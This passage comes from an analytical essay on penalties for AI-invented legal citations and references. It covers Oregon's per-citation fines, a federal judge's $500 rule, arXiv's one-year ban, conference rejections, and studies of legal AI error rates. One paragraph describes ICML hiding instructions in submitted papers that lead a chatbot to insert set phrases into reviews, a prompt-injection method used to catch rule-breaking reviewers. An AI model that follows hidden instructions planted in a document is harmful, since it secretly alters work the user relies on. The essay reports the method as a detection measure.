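Researchers face few of the limits that litigants face in choosing a forum. An author who doesn't want to risk arXiv's one-year ban can post the paper on a general repository such as Zenodo within an hour, for free. ArXiv's announcement drew wide coverage, so the difference is well known. A court can also refer a sanctioned lawyer to the state bar, which can affect the lawyer's work in other courts, while arXiv's ban applies only to arXiv.

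Authors stay on arXiv mainly because physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists look for new papers there. A careful author would lose readers by leaving and gain almost nothing. An author who trusts a chatbot's references sees no danger, so has no reason to leave either. The authors with the most to gain from leaving are those who suspect that their references are false and don't intend to check them, perhaps because they produce papers in bulk.

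If many authors respond to the ban by leaving arXiv, its own figures would make the ban look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 papers a month on arXiv contained invented references before the ban. Afterwards, authors check and correct 50 such papers a month before posting, post 40 elsewhere uncorrected and still post 10 uncorrected on arXiv. Papers with invented references would fall by 90% on arXiv but by only 50% overall.

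To find out whether people leave arXiv for a more lenient forum, a researcher would have to follow individual authors, because total submissions can keep growing while some authors leave, especially if AI makes papers quicker to write. The researcher could take everyone who posted on arXiv in the year before May 2026, find where they posted their later papers, and compare them with authors in a field that uses arXiv less. If the papers posted elsewhere contain no more invented references than those still posted on arXiv, fear of the ban probably didn't drive their authors away.

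## What happens when the penalty is fixed in advance?

In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals began imposing a set fine for each false citation. Over the next six months, judges in the state decided at least seven more such cases, enough to show how closely they followed that amount. A federal judge in California and the preprint server arXiv have also announced fixed penalties, and some research conferences now reject papers over AI misuse.

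### Oregon sets a price

In the first case, *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the studio's lawyer filed a brief in the Oregon Court of Appeals that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed an invented statement of law to a real one. The opposing party, Charles Ringo, was representing himself. The judges struck the brief and asked for an explanation. The lawyer apologized but never made clear how the errors had happened. Chief Judge Lagesen wrote that this gave the court little reason to expect better conduct without a sanction. She charged the lawyer $500 per false citation and $1,000 per invented quotation or statement of law, for a total of $2,000.

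Lagesen based the figures on other courts' decisions, but the four she cited had imposed lump sums of $1,000 to $10,000, so the fine per item seems to be her court's own idea. She did not explain why the fine for a false quotation is twice the fine for a nonexistent case. The difference might be justified because false quotations are harder to detect. A search exposes a nonexistent case in seconds, while someone has to read a real case to find that a quotation isn't there.

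The ruling left later judges considerable discretion because the court set the penalty amounts while deciding one dispute and did not adopt them as a court rule. Lagesen also called the amounts reasonable "at least" for a lawyer's apparent first offense. The lawyer who paid could not have known the amounts beforehand, since nobody could have looked them up before December 3, 2025.

### A federal judge borrows the scale

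Nine days later Mark Clarke, a federal magistrate judge in Oregon, applied the *Ringo* formula in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's fight over a winery. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included invented quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), Clarke fined him $7,500 for the cases and $8,000 for eight of the quotations, a total of $15,500.

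That fine was 14% of what the two lawyers on the case owed in total. In March 2026 Clarke ordered them to pay $94,704.38 towards the defendants' costs and fees, with the local Oregon lawyer paying 15% of that for failing to take a meaningful part in the case (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). He also dismissed the claims of Brigandi's client, who had sought $12 million (ABA Journal, *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*). The scale has no figure for a lawyer who fails to supervise or a client who may have generated the citations, so Clarke had to decide both consequences without it.

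Clarke worried that lawyers might treat a known penalty as a fee for skipping the work. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." A lawyer might decide that handing research to a chatbot is worth an occasional $500 penalty.

Some rough numbers show when he would be right. Suppose one in 20 of a chatbot's citations is invented, and looking up a case takes a minute, or $5 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. At $500 per invented case, an unchecked citation would cost the lawyer $25 on average if courts caught every one, so checking is worthwhile if they catch more than one in five. Now suppose one in 20 of the chatbot's summaries of real cases is wrong, and reading a case to find out takes 20 minutes, or $100. At $1,000 per false statement, an unchecked summary would cost $50 on average even if courts caught every error.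 On these assumptions, the scale is high enough to make lawyers look up cases but too low to make them read the cases, even though the fine for misdescribing a case is double the fine for citing an invented one.

Clarke's solution was to add the opponent's fees, which a lawyer can't calculate before filing. That gives up some of the predictability a scale is supposed to provide, but it may deter better. In the Israeli experiment described earlier, students broke a rule less often when they were unsure how large the fine would be.

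A set amount didn't bring quick payment either. Vaquill AI reports that Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by June 12, 2026, when the court ordered him to show why it should not hold him in contempt. In July he asked the court to drop the sanctions, saying he had never used AI and had been ill. The formula converts a count into a sum, but a lawyer can still dispute whether he owes anything.

### What counts as one false citation?

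A fixed fine per item requires a definition of an item, and Oregon's judges have counted differently. Vaquill AI notes that Clarke charged only for quotations that the briefs attributed to real authorities, and added nothing for three more attributed to nonexistent cases. Three months later, a Court of Appeals panel counted nine false quotations in another brief, including some attributed to nonexistent cases. Under the panel's method, Brigandi's fine would have been $18,500.

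Some bad citations are partly real. In October 2025 another federal judge in Oregon, Michael Simon, found two bad citations in a filing by the law firm Buchalter. He called one "totally fake" and the other "almost real," because a case of that name existed but in a state court, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. On the Oregon scale, the penalty could have been $500 or $1,000, depending on how a judge classified the second citation.

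In *Green Building Initiative, Inc. v. Peacock* (2025), three weeks before *Ringo*, Judge Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon wrote that he was satisfied with the steps the firm had taken and would impose no formal sanctions. The associate had accepted responsibility, and the firm had promised to train its lawyers. *Ringo* would not have required a different result, since the scale sets the size of a fine only after a judge has decided to impose one.

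### From $16,500 to $10,000

In November 2024, William Ghiorso, a lawyer in Salem, Oregon, filed the brief with nine false quotations in a case against the state's liquor and cannabis regulator. It also cited at least 15 nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyer emailed him about the problem in April 2025 and mentioned it in a brief two weeks later. Ghiorso did nothing until judges questioned him in court in November 2025.

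In March 2026 the judges calculated that the *Ringo* formula required a fine of at least $16,500, but fined Ghiorso $10,000. They capped the fine because he had answered their order before *Ringo* came out, explained in detail how the errors arose, and reportedly introduced new checks in his office. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* links the reduction to his poor health, but the judges did not give that as a reason. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), his illness appears only in his own account of how he came to file the brief.

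These reasons don't fit the rest of the record very well. The lawyer in *Ringo* had no advance notice of the scale either and paid the full amount. The judges also found that Ghiorso had minimized the problem until he had to face them, yet they gave him a discount for a detailed explanation that came seven months late. They didn't show how they arrived at $10,000, which is 39% below the formula's minimum. A lawyer in a similar position could now predict the starting figure but not the reduction.

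The scale still made the decision easier to assess. Because the judges started from a published figure, they had to explain a $6,500 difference, and anyone can check whether their reasons justify it. Readers can't check Judge Castel's reasons for choosing $5,000 in *Mata* in the same way.

Ghiorso's brief and Brigandi's three contained almost the same amount of false material. The formula gave $16,500 for Ghiorso and $15,500 for Brigandi, but Ghiorso owed $10,000, while Brigandi owed about $96,000 including his share of the fees. According to Vaquill AI, Ghiorso's client could also file a corrected brief, while Brigandi's client lost her claims. Clarke found that Brigandi had tried to cover up the errors, which justifies a heavier penalty. But almost all of the extra money he owed was for the other side's legal fees, which the formula doesn't cover.

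### A flat $500 for people without lawyers

Before Ghiorso was fined, the Oregon Court of Appeals had dropped the formula for people who represent themselves. Keith Powell, who represented himself in an appeal over unemployment benefits, filed briefs with several invented cases and multiple invented quotations. Under the formula, two of each would have cost a lawyer $3,000. In *Powell v. Employment Dept* (2026), decided ten weeks after *Ringo*, the court ordered him to pay $500. The judges cited *Ringo* on the time that false citations waste, but did not mention its formula when setting the amount.

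A judge in a separate lawsuit had already admonished Powell about bad citations, and he had acknowledged them in writing nearly 12 weeks before his appeal was argued. But he never told the appeals court that his briefs there might have the same problem.

Oregon courts then applied the same $500 penalty in other cases. In *Boersma v. Davenport* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals followed *Powell* and charged $500 to Heather Boersma, another self-represented litigant who had cited several invented cases. She too had learned of citation errors in a separate appeal and had not checked this one. In June the Oregon Supreme Court approved a third $500 penalty in *Witkin v. McGreevy* (2026). The man penalized, who had represented himself, said he had not known that AI could invent authorities. He accepted responsibility and agreed to the amount, and the justices let him file a corrected response.

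A lower penalty for people without legal training is easy to defend, but a flat one is harder to justify because it ignores how much they filed and what they knew. Powell and Boersma had both received warnings, while the man in *Witkin* said he hadn't known the risk, and all three paid the same. Someone who invents one case pays as much as someone who invents ten. The sum is small for a lawyer but may be a lot for someone like Powell, who had just lost his claim to unemployment benefits.

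The Supreme Court chose another kind of penalty for repeated misuse. In the same week as *Witkin*, it dismissed a petition whose supporting papers, prepared with a tool called LegalAI, cited nonexistent cases. The justices had given the plaintiffs a chance to correct the papers, but less than 12 hours later the plaintiffs filed a declaration citing at least four cases that do not exist, according to *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026). Four false citations would cost a lawyer $2,000 on the scale, which doesn't specify when a party should lose the right to be heard.

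### The judges who made the scale set it aside

In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals stopped short of using the formula against a lawyer in *Williams v. Honl*. Her opening brief cited nine cases, and for six of them it gave invented quotations or legal points that the cases could not plausibly support. After reading the other side's answer, she asked to file an amended brief that "corrects the legal standard and citations." She did not mention AI until the court ordered her to explain.

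At $1,000 for each false quotation or statement, the formula would have produced a penalty of at least $6,000. Lagesen instead ordered the appellant's attorneys to pay the opponent's legal fees of $8,044.25, and nothing to the court. She reasoned that the award compensated the person the brief had harmed, that it was already a significant penalty, and that the lawyer's response made a repeat unlikely.

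The opponent's lawyer and her assistant had billed about 23 hours, at an average of $350 an hour. If the opponent had represented herself, as Ringo did, she would have had no lawyer's bill to be repaid. The fee award compensated for a harm that the scale ignores, but it also reintroduced a kind of variation that a scale is supposed to remove.

The same three judges decided *Ringo* and *Williams*, so a difference between judges can't explain the change. The panel that fined Ghiorso and did the arithmetic had none of the same members. In both *Ringo* and *Williams*, Lagesen was interested in whether the lawyer would do it again, which counting citations can't show.

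| Decision | Who filed | False material | Amount by the scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* (federal, November 2025) | Law firm | Two citations, one "almost real" | $500 to $1,000 | No formal sanction |
| *Ringo* (December 2025) | Lawyer | Two citations, one statement of law | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| *Couvrette* (federal, December 2025 and March 2026) | Two lawyers | 15 citations, eight quotations charged | $15,500 | $15,500, plus $94,704.38 in costs and fees; claims dismissed |
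| *Powell* (February 2026) | Self-represented | Several cases, multiple quotations | Not calculated | $500 |
| Ghiorso's case (March 2026) | Lawyer | At least 15 citations and nine quotations | At least $16,500 | $10,000 |
| *Williams* (April 2026) | Lawyer | False quotations or legal points for six cases | At least $6,000 | $8,044.25 in fees |
| *Boersma* (May 2026) | Self-represented | Several cases | Not calculated | $500 |
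| *Witkin* (June 2026) | Self-represented | Several false authorities | Not calculated | $500, by agreement |

Only two of the eight decisions include a fine that matches the formula, and one of those added a much larger sum for fees. Within five months, the scale had become an optional starting point for fining lawyers.

The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, issued after *Williams*, requires people who use generative AI to confirm that every case exists, that every quotation appears in the case cited, and that every paraphrase is objectively reasonable. The possible penalties it lists include striking the filing, payments to the court, legal fees and dismissal. It refers readers to *Ringo*, *Powell* and *Williams* but does not set an amount per citation, so someone who read only the notice would not know what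 penalty to expect for a mistake.

### Did false filings become rarer?

No count shows that the fixed penalty reduced false citations in Oregon. Ankur Doshi, general counsel of the Oregon State Bar, estimated that about five filings with AI fabrications had been identified in the state, too few to show a trend (OPB, 2026). The Court of Appeals wrote in its notice that it was receiving a growing number of such filings, but judges who had recently sanctioned several people may also have been checking more closely.

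The Oregon cases are a poor test of deterrence. Ghiorso filed his brief more than a year before *Ringo*, Brigandi filed his between January and May 2025, and Powell's appeal was argued before the scale existed. The response in *Witkin* came in March 2026, after *Ringo*, but its author said he didn't know that AI could make up cases, so no penalty would have deterred him. A fair test would compare the rate of invented citations in all lawyers' briefs before and after December 2025.

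### Judge Kato's $500 fine

Kenly Kiya Kato, a federal judge in the Central District of California, has fixed a penalty that litigants in her cases can read before they file. Her *Civil Standing Order* requires anyone who uses generative AI to write part of a filing to attach a declaration that discloses the use and confirms that they have checked the content. Failing to comply, or citing nonexistent or inaccurate sources, brings a $500 sanction for each violation. The order applies equally to self-represented litigants. None of the other judges whose AI rules Sidley quotes specifies a dollar amount.

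Kato's fine avoids the notice problem in the first Oregon cases, but it is crude. A lawyer who checked every line and forgot the declaration owes the same as one who invented a case. The order separates first violations from later ones but charges the same for both. It also leaves "violation" undefined. Brigandi's 15 nonexistent cases in three briefs would cost $1,500 if Kato counted briefs, or $7,500 if she counted cases. "Inaccurate" sources might include a real case with the wrong page number.

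Clarke's worry about a price that is worth paying applies more strongly here. If AI saves a lawyer ten hours of research at $300 an hour, the saving is six times the fine, even before counting the chance that the misuse goes unnoticed. In the same paragraph, Kato reminds lawyers of their duties under Rule 11 and does not rule out a heavier sanction for serious misconduct. If she imposed one, the $500 would be a minimum, and lawyers would again have to guess how severe the penalty could be.

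The fixed sum could also conflict with Rule 11's limit on sanctions, since $500 may be more than it takes to deter a tenant with no lawyer. But challenging a $500 fine would usually cost far more than paying it, so an appeals court may never decide whether a judge can set a fine in advance.

### ArXiv's one-year ban

ArXiv's penalty for "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output is much heavier. After a one-year ban, the author can post a paper on arXiv only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. This condition removes much of the value of a preprint server, and it may hurt a productive author more than the ban does.

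The penalty is the same for one invented reference as for 40, whereas under Oregon's formula it at least rises with the number. The ban also affects researchers differently depending on their career stage. A professor with a long publication record can wait a year, but a doctoral student looking for a first job may lose the only year in which a preprint could help.

Every listed author is responsible for the whole paper. If a doctoral student adds an invented reference to a paper with four co-authors, all five can lose access. That gives the senior authors a stronger reason to check the references than if only the student were liable, but it also punishes people who reasonably trusted a colleague. In the Wyoming case described earlier, the judge fined the lawyer who drafted the filing three times as much as each of the two others whose names were on it, a distinction that a ban of fixed length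 doesn't allow. Large physics collaborations put thousands of names on a single paper. Moderators seem unlikely to ban them all over one reference, and if they would make an exception there, the penalty isn't entirely fixed.

Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects authors against wrongful bans. People made mistakes in references long before chatbots, and a wrong year or a misspelled name proves little. A reference to a real paper under a slightly different title resembles Judge Simon's "almost real" case, and a moderator should probably let it pass. But this caution also means that the ban catches mainly clumsy offenders. An author who replaces invented references with real papers, without reading them, leaves no evidence of the kind arXiv requires.

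Reviewing the evidence before a ban and allowing an appeal afterwards give authors further protection. These safeguards matter more for a heavy penalty than for a $500 fine, because an author who is banned by mistake can lose a year of visibility even if a later appeal succeeds. But they take up moderators' time, and critics already doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at its scale. Moderators who expect an argument over every ban might also impose fewer bans, as some judges avoided the compulsory sanctions of the 1980s.

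How evenly the ban applies in practice will depend on detection. Suppose 400 papers a month contain an invented reference and moderators find 20 of them. Only those 20 would lead to one-year bans. That gap in treatment is wider than most differences between judges, and a fixed penalty does nothing to close it. Enforcement would also be systematically unfair if moderators looked more closely at papers by unknown authors. As with court filings, running every paper through a reference checker would treat authors more equally. If arXiv published the number of papers flagged, bans imposed and appeals upheld, outsiders could judge how evenly it applies the ban.

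### Conferences reject papers

Machine learning conferences can use a simpler penalty, which is to reject a paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this in 2026 to punish reviewers. It requires many authors to review other people's papers, and some had agreed to do so without AI. The organizers hid instructions in the submitted files that a human reader would not notice but that would make a chatbot put particular phrases into the review. They then rejected hundreds of papers whose authors had broken the agreement as reviewers.

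The evidence was strong, and the organizers looked for it in the same way across reviews, so luck played a smaller part in who was punished than it does at arXiv. The weak point is proportionality, since the rejected papers may have been good and their other authors may have had nothing to do with the reviews. The detection method catches only people who give the whole file to a chatbot, and it will work less well now that reviewers know about it.

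Conferences have treated invented references less consistently. Before its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) warned authors that it could reject papers without review over AI-generated falsehoods. NeurIPS, another large conference, had already accepted its 2025 papers when GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported in January 2026 that roughly 50 of them contained about 100 invented references. The organizers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research.

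That is a reasonable point about the science, but arXiv takes the opposite view, that authors who haven't checked their references can't be trusted about the rest. An author with one invented reference could face rejection at ICLR, keep an accepted paper at NeurIPS, and be barred from arXiv for a year. Timing explains part of the difference. Rejecting a paper before review is easy for the organizers, while withdrawing one after publication is a public accusation that they would have to defend. If conferences checked references when authors submit, they could use the milder penalty of rejection and avoid having to choose between withdrawing a paper and doing nothing.

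## How do rules and penalties keep up as AI changes?

A court that publishes a rule or a scale of fines has to decide in advance which errors matter, and often which tools cause them. The errors and the tools both keep changing as AI develops. Judges who decide case by case can respond to new problems as they arise, but other people can learn from their decisions only if they can find them and the decisions are consistent.

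### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

Court records show that AI errors have not simply shifted since *Mata* from inventing cases to misquoting or misdescribing real ones. That shift might be expected, because a chatbot without a search tool had to make up its cases, while newer tools can look up real ones. But Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation for *Mata*, so all three types of error were there from the start.

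Charlotin's lists also allow a rough comparison over time. The table shows how many rulings involved each type of error among the 50 he listed for November 4–18, 2025, and the 50 he listed for May 19–29, 2026. A ruling can appear in more than one row.

| Rulings that involved | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something invented, usually a case | 41 | 42 |
| A real source misdescribed | 21 | 28 |
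| A false quotation | 15 | 14 |

Invented material was as common as before. Misdescribed sources rose from 42% of rulings to 56%, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. In 26 of the 28 May rulings with a misdescribed source, the filing also contained something invented. A brief whose only fault is a wrong summary of a real case is easier to miss, because an invented case gives the judge a reason to check everything else. The true share of misdescribed cases is therefore probably higher. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, puts the share at 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database by October.

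Demir also ran an experiment that helps to explain how real cases come to be cited for things they never decided. Each question gave a model an excerpt from a court opinion and five statements of what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, and a sixth option was that none of them was right. On those questions, six text-generating models chose a wrong statement 38% to 86% of the time. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones would presumably do better. A different kind of model, which gives a probability for each option, chose a wrong statement only 30% of the time, but it declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

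AI errors can also involve the facts of a case. Charlotin lists a Maryland lawsuit from January 2026 with one invented exhibit or submission and four misdescribed ones. In May, a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the bar over similar invented material.

Newer models do not always make fewer errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. A court that wrote its rules in mid-2024 on the assumption that invented cases were disappearing would have been wrong within 18 months. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so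 the newest models may have different error rates.

### An exemption for trusted tools

Magistrate Judge Quinn's order in New Jersey requires a certificate from anyone who uses generative AI but exempts Westlaw and LexisNexis. The exemption makes sense for the databases that lawyers have searched for decades, but both companies now also sell AI that writes answers. Judges seem to trust these products. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges, and the 112 who replied used AI built into legal research services more often than general chatbots.

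*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). LLRX also warns that the study dates from May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's owner released CoCounsel in August 2025.

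Later tests cover the exempted tools only in part. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. However, a fifty-state survey is an unusually hard task, and the researchers had to shorten the questions for Westlaw's tool to fit its 300-character limit. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also contained mistakes. Correcting it raised the score of the researchers' own tool from 83% to 92%, but they did not rescore the commercial tools, so those scores may be too low.

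AI did better in another test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on 200 research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis, were absent.

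Connecting a model to real sources helps, but how much depends on the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that search a collection of laws and write an answer from what they find. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The best system used GPT-5 and the worst used a small open model. Questions typical of ordinary citizens generally produced more errors than questions typical of legal experts, which is a problem for people who represent themselves in court.

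A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave an example of such an error. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the Westlaw and Lexis tools might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions. The lawyer then reads the case and finds that the court did not say this.

On April 3, 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Vaquill quotes the judges' warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." The case shows that CoCounsel can fail, but a single brief is not enough to tell how often it does.

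The wider record has the same limit. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings each tool helped to write, so these figures can't show which tools are riskier. But an exemption for legal products would leave out a sizeable share of the cases where the tool is known.

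A lawyer who uses an exempted tool before Quinn still has to check the result, because Rule 11 applies regardless of the tool. The exemption removes only the reminder to check, which lawyers who trust a familiar brand may need most.

A rule in the Eastern District of Texas went out of date in another way. It required only self-represented litigants to verify computer-generated content, apparently on the assumption that lawyers would do so anyway. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers then rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. In October 2025 the court extended the duty to everyone who uses generative AI, and Sidley lists no exempted products in the new text.

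### Naming the tool or naming the result

A rule can depend on which tool someone used or on what ends up in the filing. The CoCounsel brief in *Farris* and the Nebraska brief in *State v. Smith* show the difference. The Nebraska brief cited two fictitious cases, although its lawyer denied using AI to write that part.

| Rule | What sets off the duty | *Farris* | *Smith*, if the lawyer used no AI |
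|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn's order | Generative AI other than Westlaw and LexisNexis | Arguably exempt | Not covered |
| Eastern District of Texas | Any generative AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Florida's filing rule | Any legal authority in a filing | Covered | Covered |

*Farris* is only "arguably" exempt because it's unclear whether "Westlaw" in the order includes an assistant that the same company sells. Diver would call an exemption by brand name transparent, since lawyers know the names. But how well the exemption matches the judge's purpose depends on what the companies sell under those names, which they can change without telling the court.

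Recent proposals mostly specify the result they require. Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, according to Demir. In Northern California, Magistrate Judge Cisneros attributes "any errors by computer-based tools" to whoever signed the paper. In Central California, Judge Wright's certificate covers text from old templates as well as from AI, which is sensible because lawyers can copy mistakes from templates too.

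Rules that name AI have the advantage of warning people about the source of the risk. Without that warning, a self-represented litigant who trusts a chatbot may read "all authorities must exist" and feel sure that the ones it supplied do. Some orders also ask for the name of the tool, as Magistrate Judge Love's does in Eastern Texas. If someone collected the answers, courts could learn which products make errors.

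A rule that names the result also leaves gaps. Florida's line covers legal authorities, so only the general duties about facts apply to an invented exhibit. Checking that a source is cited accurately is also harder than checking that it exists. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI look for them. Their best system, built on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors, including 83% of misstated holdings and 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, so a court using it would still need people to check them.

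### How long must a rule last?

Kaplow's break-even formula gives the number of cases a rule needs to repay its drafting cost, but not the time. If $N^*$ is that number and $n$ is the number of cases a year, the rule must stay accurate for

$$T^* = \frac{N^*}{n}$$

years. With the earlier illustrative figures, a rule that needs 800 cases must last two years at 400 cases a year.

A rate of 400 cases a year is roughly right for the United States as a whole, since Vaquill counted 361 entries involving lawyers in 2026 up to October 10, but no single court sees nearly that many. At 20 cases a year, the same rule would take 40 years to recover its cost. If a court copied another court's text and needed only 29 cases, it would recover its cost in under 18 months at that rate.

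A rule tied to a particular model would have much less time to recover its cost. The free version of ChatGPT had at least eight default models between late 2023 and late 2025, or about one every three months. If a rule became inaccurate with each change, it would need 3,200 cases a year to recover its cost before the next change.

Most rules lose their value more slowly. Suppose a rule against citing invented cases saves effort in 400 cases in its first year, and the share of AI errors it covers then falls by 30% a year as tools improve. It helps in 280 cases in the second year and 196 in the third, which takes the total past 800. If coverage halves every year instead, the rule helps in 400 cases, then 200, then 100, and the total never quite reaches 800. Unlike an outdated exemption, a rule that covers less each year does no harm if judges keep their general powers, but it stops being worth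 the original expense.

When a rule is cheap to revise, each version does not need to last as long. If an update costs $30,000 and each case under an accurate rule saves $350, the savings cover the cost after 86 cases, or about 11 weeks at the national rate. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that lawmakers write tax codes in great detail and often revise them. In his view, the prospect of change makes a rule less useful but not useless. A standard can change without anyone rewriting it, but that makes it harder to predict. Judges expect more of a "reasonable inquiry" in 2026 than they did in 2023, for example, but a lawyer could not tell that from the wording, which is the same.

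### What case-by-case decisions teach

Courts quickly settled the duty to verify through precedent, which Kaplow describes as a partial conversion of a standard into a rule. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times, by Lexis's count. Westlaw had added a heading for lawyers' use of AI to its index of legal topics, with 54 points of law under it, according to UNC Law Library. Courts took longer to decide whether using a reputable tool excuses the lawyer. The judge in *Flowz Digital* rejected that excuse in 2025, and an appeals court gave its warning about trusted providers in *Farris* the next year. Precedent therefore covered the new tools while Quinn's order still exempted them.

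Penalties show no such progress. In four US rulings that Charlotin lists for May 20–27, 2026, nearly three years after *Mata*, outcomes still varied widely for lawyers whose filings contained invented cases. One lawyer received a warning in Delaware, another no sanction in California and a third a $2,000 fine in Indiana. The fourth, in Oklahoma, faced a bill of $22,749, a referral to the bar and an audit of the firm's knowledge base. The entries are too brief to show how similar the filings were, but a lawyer reading them would learn little about what to expect. In the Indiana case, a magistrate judge had recommended $7,500 eight months earlier, so even two judges in the same court differed by $5,500 on the same facts.

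The difference arises partly because the question of duty has a yes-or-no answer on which judges already agreed, while a penalty depends on several factors and each case shows only one combination of them. Appeals could narrow the range of penalties, but few lawyers would pay for an appeal to save $2,000, and appeals courts largely defer to trial judges on sanctions.

Many rulings also offer no useful guidance on penalties. Of the 50 in late May, 11 recorded no consequence and 12 recorded only a warning. Even the person who receives a warning may not learn from it. In *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho*, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff in New Mexico in November 2025 for citing invented and misdescribed cases. It found more of both in May 2026 and issued another warning.

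Courts can compare approaches to AI only if judges try different ones. Seven of the 12 Central California judges in Sidley's survey use the same wording for their AI declaration. This makes things easier for lawyers, but it means those seven judges are testing only one approach.

Kaplow's case for deciding late is that courts can learn in the meantime. But he adds that many precedents are set with little more information than judges had at the start, and that commissioning a study may be a quicker way to learn. Both points apply to AI misuse. Judges needed no new facts in 2023 to see that lawyers must not cite invented cases, and another hundred sanctions rulings would not reveal how often CoCounsel is wrong, because courts see only its failures. Studies can measure error rates, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that they appear slowly while the tools change rapidly, and that each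 covers only particular products doing particular tasks at one point in time.

Precedents also lose value over time, and Kaplow cites earlier work by William Landes and Richard Posner that compares a body of precedent to depreciating capital. In *Cojom*, the November 2025 case with the $500 fine, the Connecticut judge called AI "too unsophisticated" and said its reliability was questionable "at this juncture." A later court could decide that this reasoning applied only to the AI of 2025. Castel's reasoning in *Mata*, that a fake opinion is not existing law, should last much longer because it does not depend on how good the tools are.

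### When penalties discourage owning up

Suppose a lawyer discovers after filing that one cited case doesn't exist, and nobody else has noticed. Leaving aside professional duty, the lawyer will confess only if

$$K_c < p \times K_h$$

where $K_c$ is the penalty after a confession, $K_h$ is the penalty for hiding the error and being caught, and $p$ is the chance of being caught. If the two penalties are equal, the lawyer always does better by keeping quiet, unless detection is certain. A fixed fine or ban that makes no allowance for people who report themselves therefore rewards silence.

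A discount for confessing has to be very large to persuade a lawyer not to hide an error. With a 10% chance of being caught and a $5,000 fine for hiding the error, silence costs $500 on average, so a $1,000 fine after a confession is still too high. Doubling both fines changes nothing, because confessing would cost $2,000 and silence an average of $1,000. Tripling only the fine for concealment, to $15,000, would raise the average cost of silence to $1,500 and make confession cheaper.

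Publicity makes the problem much worse. If exposure costs the lawyer $8,000 in lost business, confessing means losing that amount for certain, while staying silent carries only a one-in-ten chance of losing it. Even if the court waived the fine after a confession, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $72,000 before confessing became the cheaper choice, and that is far more than any fine in Rodriguez's list.

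Judges do tell lawyers to confess. MPR News (2025) quotes similar advice from Maura Grossman, the professor who criticised AI certificates: "You are likely to get a harsher penalty if you don't come clean." The two lawyers whom the western appeals court suspended for six months had filed a motion to correct their brief. The judges wrote that a lighter penalty might have been warranted if the motion had disclosed the use of AI and apologised. They told lawyers who find an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to "disclose its source." But the judges didn't say how much lighter the penalty would have been, so a lawyer deciding whether to confess has to guess at $K_c$.

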